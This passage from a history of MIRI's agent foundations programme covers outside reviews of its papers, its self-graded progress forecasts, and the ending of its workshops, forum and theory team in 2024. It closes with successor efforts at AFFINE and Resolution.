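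One enthusiastic reader made so much difference because there was so little evidence. A small review can catch a faulty proof, as this one did, or show that several experts read a paper carefully without being impressed, but five results with at most two outside readers each are too few to measure the quality of a whole research programme. The advisers' best-known estimate, which came from a discussion, was that the papers amounted to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. That estimate can't be more precise than the reviewers' own guesses, which for one paper ranged from a day to several weeks.

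The choice of advisers may also have mattered. A commenter on Dewey's post pointed out that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the institute. Open Philanthropy reported that he was the most optimistic of the four. MIRI had warned in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, it's hard to say what outside evidence could have counted against its work.

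### MIRI's forecasts of its own progress

MIRI also graded its own research progress. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares forecast that year's progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). Each grade depends on the largest result in a field, so ten modest results count the same as one. Scott Garrabrant regrouped the subjects and made the 2018 forecasts in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). The table uses each forecast's original categories.

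| Year | Subject | Forecast | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Logical uncertainty and reasoning from inside the world | 2 | 2 |
| 2017 | Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| 2017 | Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | Tolerance of human error | 1 | 2 |
| 2017 | Specifying values | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| 2018 | Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| 2018 | Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
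| 2018 | Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | Other | 2 | 2 |

The big surprise in 2017 was Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a smarter successor. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) attributes the surprise to significant progress on tiling agents. *2016 in review* (2017) had reported a similar surprise, with a forecast of "limited" and a result of "modest-to-strong". The scores could include results that MIRI hadn't yet written up, so outsiders can't check the 2017 score if it rests on Soares's unpublished solution.

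The 2018 scores cover only published work. MIRI kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected, which may explain why no subject scored above its forecast. MIRI then stopped making forecasts because it couldn't predict what it would disclose. To its credit, it pointed out that the new categories made its record look better. It had underestimated its progress on Vingean reflection in 2016 and overestimated its progress on values and human error, and these mistakes partly cancel out when the subjects are combined.

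A statement Soares made in 2015 provides somewhat better evidence. He named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Logical induction came little more than a year later, and he counted it as serious progress on two or perhaps three of them. Although he was judging his own work, he had named the problems beforehand.

### Publication and use by others

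Several results passed peer review. Soares's replies cite the HOL paper, from a 2015 conference on theorem proving; the paper on reflective oracles, from a logic conference that year; and the papers on the Benford test and the grain of truth, from two AI conferences in 2016. The logical induction paper, which impressed reviewers most, was still a working paper then, but a shorter version appeared at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in 2017. *The Journal of Philosophy* published the revised paper on functional decision theory in 2020.

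Peer review is good evidence that a result is new and competently argued, but weaker evidence that it is complete. The 2016 paper on the grain of truth passed peer review with a gap that Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues filled only in 2025. Peer review also provides almost no evidence about safety. The HOL paper left out its AI motivation, so its reviewers did not have to judge that motivation.

Later use is a better sign that a result advanced its field. Hutter, a leading theorist of ideal agents, is still interested in reflective oracles, although two of his co-authors on the 2025 paper had also written the 2016 one. FairBot and PrudentBot have become standard examples in work on programs that read one another's code. Oesterheld, who had no part in the 2013 paper, tested whether they cooperate with newer designs. Pallavi-Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offered an alternative to logical induction. MIRI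 also reported that Vanessa Kosoy had applied the methods of logical induction to ordinary sequence prediction, but she was one of the institute's research associates. Functional decision theory now appears in academic philosophy as a rival to the older theories, in work by Levinstein, who helped introduce it, and Isaacs. The recent theorems about trust between an agent and its successors come mostly from people who worked on the problem at MIRI.

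## Why the workshops and the forum ended

Much of this later use came after MIRI had stopped working in the way that produced the results. It stopped in four steps over more than seven years.

| What ended | When | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| The working workshops | Ninth and last meeting of the main series, 11–13 November 2016 | Internal research retreats |
| The forum | 29 October 2018 | The AI Alignment Forum |
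| Open publication by default | Announced in November 2018, after a gradual change from early 2017 | Private results, with occasional releases |
| The agent foundations team | End of June 2024 | Independent research |

These steps had different causes. For example, MIRI explained quite clearly why its team left in 2024, but that explanation doesn't fit the workshops, which had gradually stopped years earlier, while the institute was growing.

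### From workshops to retreats

The main series lasted almost exactly four years. A few smaller meetings followed, and the last on MIRI's list took place in July 2018.

In its April 2017 strategy update, MIRI reported a smaller budget for events because it was holding more internal retreats and fewer gatherings like the 2015 summer workshops and the 2016 colloquium. But it planned to increase its overall spending from $1.75 million in 2016 to between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017. It then raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, with about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. In September 2018, MIRI (2018) announced another $1.7 million in large gifts and grants. Funding still limited what MIRI could do, but it could easily have paid for a few long-weekend workshops.

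The workshops may have ended partly because MIRI had hired people who used to attend from outside, though MIRI didn't give this as a reason. Seven of the thirteen people at the November 2016 meeting came from outside the institute, and by the end of 2017 MIRI had hired four of those seven: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. The workshops had always been partly a way to recruit, and after these hires a staff retreat could bring together much of the same group.

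The workshops and the forum probably ended more because the workshop hosts had turned to other research than because people left MIRI. Fallenstein, Soares and Yudkowsky, three of the four regular hosts of the introductory workshops, came up with the ideas behind MIRI's new research. Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, who had both helped write the logical induction paper, did leave. By November 2017 Taylor was working independently and Critch was at the University of California, Berkeley. But MIRI hired more theorists that year than it is known to have lost, so departures alone are a weak explanation.

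### Engineers in place of mathematicians

The new research depended much more on programming. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge collection of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well. The resulting system is hard to understand. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI was looking for an equally general method that people could understand from the start. Its staff were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

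At the time, MIRI gave a practical reason for the change. Previously, the only way it knew to speed up its research was to hire a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, but good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it aimed to "grow big and grow fast" and set a target of ten new researchers by the end of 2019.

Plenty of mathematically minded people were interested in the older work. In 2018 more than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer programme that MIRI helped to run, and that year's programme was more mathematical than the previous one. But MIRI lacked people whose "research taste" closely matched its own and who would therefore choose useful problems without much guidance. In 2013 Muehlhauser had made a similar complaint about newcomers to the workshops.

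MIRI changed its recruiting accordingly. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, had run summer programmes at MIRI's request in 2015 and 2016. CFAR reported that MIRI no longer needed it to run one in 2017, though CFAR did so anyway. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the two organisations held their first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop in February 2018, and at least seven more followed. These invitation-only workshops lasted four and a half days and were for people who might be good enough programmers to work at MIRI. MIRI used them to assess engineers rather than to prove theorems, as it had in its earlier workshops.

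MIRI kept working on theory, however. MIRI (2017) told donors that it would pursue the new directions alongside agent foundations, and in the summer of 2018 its six research interns worked largely on tiling agents. The move to engineering explains why the leaders' attention and most of the new jobs went to work other than theory, but not why the theory team eventually had to leave.

### Keeping results private

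In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep the results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because release was likely to improve safety in a specific way.

Soares worried mainly that an idea meant to make AI safe might also make it more powerful. He compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower limit for each answer, so that people know how large the error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an AI safety result of this kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped researchers invent the programs that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI was making.

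He also thought that secrecy would speed up the work. Researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely. Secrecy would also save the time spent writing for outsiders, many of whom misunderstood the papers anyway.

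Soares also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would give less help to people working on similar problems elsewhere, and get fewer ideas and less criticism from them. Donors would have less to judge it by, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. He expected these drawbacks to be "substantial" and hoped to offset only part of them. The workshops and the forum had been MIRI's main means of finding new people and exchanging ideas with outsiders.

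Demski, who worked under the policy for years, later disputed the claim about speed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that in his impression this slows it down significantly. He felt "somewhat burned-out" on secrecy. He recalled that there was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers made a good enough discovery, but it was never clear to him what.

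Neither Demski nor Soares was a neutral witness. Demski had just lost his job and was asking readers for money, and Soares was defending a policy he had helped to choose. Both relied on how the work felt from the inside. MIRI's most secret research did eventually fail, but it was unusually ambitious and might have failed even if it had been done openly. Logical induction, the best example in favor of openness, was itself confidential until MIRI was ready to publish it. The secrecy policy certainly made MIRI's progress much harder for others to judge.

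### A wider forum

The forum closed because the site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join, and because it covered only one approach to AI safety at a time when people were pursuing several.

Oliver Habryka, the lead developer of LessWrong, introduced the Agent Foundations Forum's successor on MIRI's blog on 29 October 2018, in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. He said he wanted to bring technical discussion of AI alignment together in one place and make it easier for newcomers to start. His team would shut down the old forum over the following weeks. MIRI helped move all the old forum's content to the new site and redirect the old web addresses.

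The new forum drew on a much larger pool of people than the old one. Each post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. Members of the Alignment Forum could promote posts and comments from LessWrong, and the system would recommend frequent contributors for membership.

The closure does not seem to have been part of MIRI's turn to secrecy, although the two were announced within weeks of each other. The new forum opened with the first instalment of *Embedded Agency*, a public introduction to agent foundations by two MIRI researchers. One day in July, during the forum's trial period, people attending MIRI's summer programme had written the 28 posts collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*. Discussion of decision theory continued after the move. The programme held another writing day in 2019, and MIRI's *September 2019 newsletter* (2019) highlighted several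 of the results, including a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on "commitment races", in which agents rush to commit themselves before their rivals do, and one by John Wentworth on markets and logical induction.

The theorists no longer had a separate forum. MIRI had built the old one partly to get away from LessWrong's other subjects, and now every post appeared on LessWrong again. At first, the new site also handled mathematics worse. If a contributor copied an equation, editing either copy changed the other without warning.

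### Hard problems and a deadline

In April 2017, MIRI's leaders were already worried that AI as generally capable as people might arrive sooner than they had thought. One reason was AlphaGo, which within a few months went from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals at Go to dominating the best. They thought its success had required no great new idea. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, but on average they now thought general AI was moderately more likely to arrive before 2035.

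At this stage the fear of running out of time was mainly a reason to hire quickly, publish less and build closer ties with leading laboratories. But the theorists were also having difficulties with the research itself. In their work on decision theory, they had largely moved from the proof-based agents studied at the early workshops to methods using probabilities and fixed-point theorems, because these had produced most of the recent progress on how an agent can trust its successors. Nobody had solved the underlying problem of counterfactuals. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI called its recent public results in agent foundations "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers, one of which was Soares's missing paper on tiling agents.

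But the work continued. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) names two new frameworks, infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public research that year. In Cartesian frames, the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Demski also had a revised argument against causal decision theory, which he considered "a large-ish decision theory result".

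The engineering-heavy research ended first. Soares wrote in December 2020 that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. Slow progress was part of the problem. He thought it was better to drop a project and look for another if it was moving too slowly to affect the first generally capable AI systems.

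This verdict was not about agent foundations, but the theorists gained nothing from it. MIRI considered housing a wider variety of research and thought about how to make its everyday workplace more like a small research retreat, because people had productive conversations at retreats. It then spent most of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and explaining its views. MIRI said in its 2024 strategy update that the agent foundations team had stayed the same size over those two years, and that MIRI had made no effort to expand it.

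In 2023, some of MIRI's staff found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers predicted general AI in less than ten years, with a median of nine. Politicians and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. These developments led MIRI to concentrate on persuading governments to stop the development of AI smarter than people, and it expected research to matter less from then on. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not try to align such AI at their present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

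Lisa Thiergart of MIRI added a dissenting note to the strategy update. She argued that in the longer run MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and that it could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory useful to regulators.

### The team leaves

MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but had grown increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that parting was best. It praised the team's "stellar work".

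MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so a lack of money was again not the problem.

One reader of the newsletter objected that if governments did halt AI development, the extra time would be useful only if somebody used it to solve the remaining problems, so an organisation that wanted a halt had every reason to keep funding such research. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee thought it was good that the work existed. This reply explains more than the announcement did, because lack of time can't be the whole reason if the plan is to get more time. The leaders must also have doubted that agent foundations research was the best use of that time.

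### Looking for a home

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, then dropped it after talking to the team. The commenter concluded that an independent group could set its own agenda, raise its own money, and no longer be part of an organisation that had little hope for its work. The commenter was helping to find a sponsor that could handle money and administration. But the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common programme, and an umbrella organisation for individuals looked more likely than a new institute.

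Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he wrote about leaving. He had spent much of his year on negotiations over the team's future, and then on grant and job applications. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly payments, and readers soon told him that his highest tier of $50 was far too low. Several people had advised him to continue much the same research, and he planned to do so, with tiling agents as his main project. He also wanted to hold more of his research discussions in public.

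Other people took over finding and training newcomers. In the spring of 2026 a new group called AFFINE brought thirty people to a country house in the Czech Republic for a month-long seminar on the basic difficulties of AI alignment. Demski, Kaarel Hänni and Vanessa Kosoy were among the mentors. The organisers told participants not to aim for results they could finish in a month. In *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), the organisers recount that participants didn't believe this at first and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled that halfway through, the organisers called everyone together and told them to stop trying to produce presentable work.

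The participants learned mostly from one another, using an app that showed who was willing to explain which subject. A month later, they rated how likely they were to recommend the seminar at an average of 9.1 out of 10. The rating shows that they enjoyed it, but it is too early to say whether the seminar will produce any research. AFFINE said in a grant application that it planned to hold a second seminar in January, run a longer fellowship, and study MIRI's workshops for ideas.

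### The new team at Resolution

In 2026 Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant joined the new agent foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. Its founders came mainly from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise between $100 million and $150 million initially. It has not published a separate budget for the agent foundations team. Even the lower figure is more than seventeen times what MIRI raised in 2017, its best fundraising year up to then.

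Unlike MIRI in its later years, Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. It also departs from MIRI's later practice by combining several kinds of research in one organization, with directors who choose their own topics and staff. The founders hope that theorists will sometimes fill gaps in experimental work, and that some ideas from agent foundations will help supervise today's language models.

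The founders intend to spend heavily on AI that does research. They reason that AI systems have become good at programming and at proving clearly stated theorems, but still lack the judgement to decide which theorems are worth proving. So people would choose the definitions and questions, and AI would do much of the mathematics and run the experiments. Proofs and experiments would each help to catch false progress that the other had missed. The founders expect this to start with fairly mundane uses, such as having one company's model check another's work. They are not confident that it will work in time, because mistakes of judgement can be very hard to spot.

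Demski has found AI increasingly useful. The AFFINE organisers quote him as saying that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, so that he could just keep making progress. Gillen, who announced the team, wrote that it wasn't clear how much AI would help with this kind of theory, but that it was worth trying. He had also worried that an organisation devoted to automating research might end up making AI more capable and leave less time for safety. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but he said that joining did not mean the team endorsed everything else done there.

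Besides its work on trust, the team is studying how minds form concepts and looking for better foundations for game theory. Gillen wants the team to be driven partly by curiosity, because he thinks researchers who care only about preventing disaster tend to gradually stop working on the deepest confusions. He doubts that the work can matter in time, and his doubts are much like those that led MIRI to drop the subject. He has the same doubts about most AI safety research, but he sees some value in continuing to build the knowledge that alignment will need. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.
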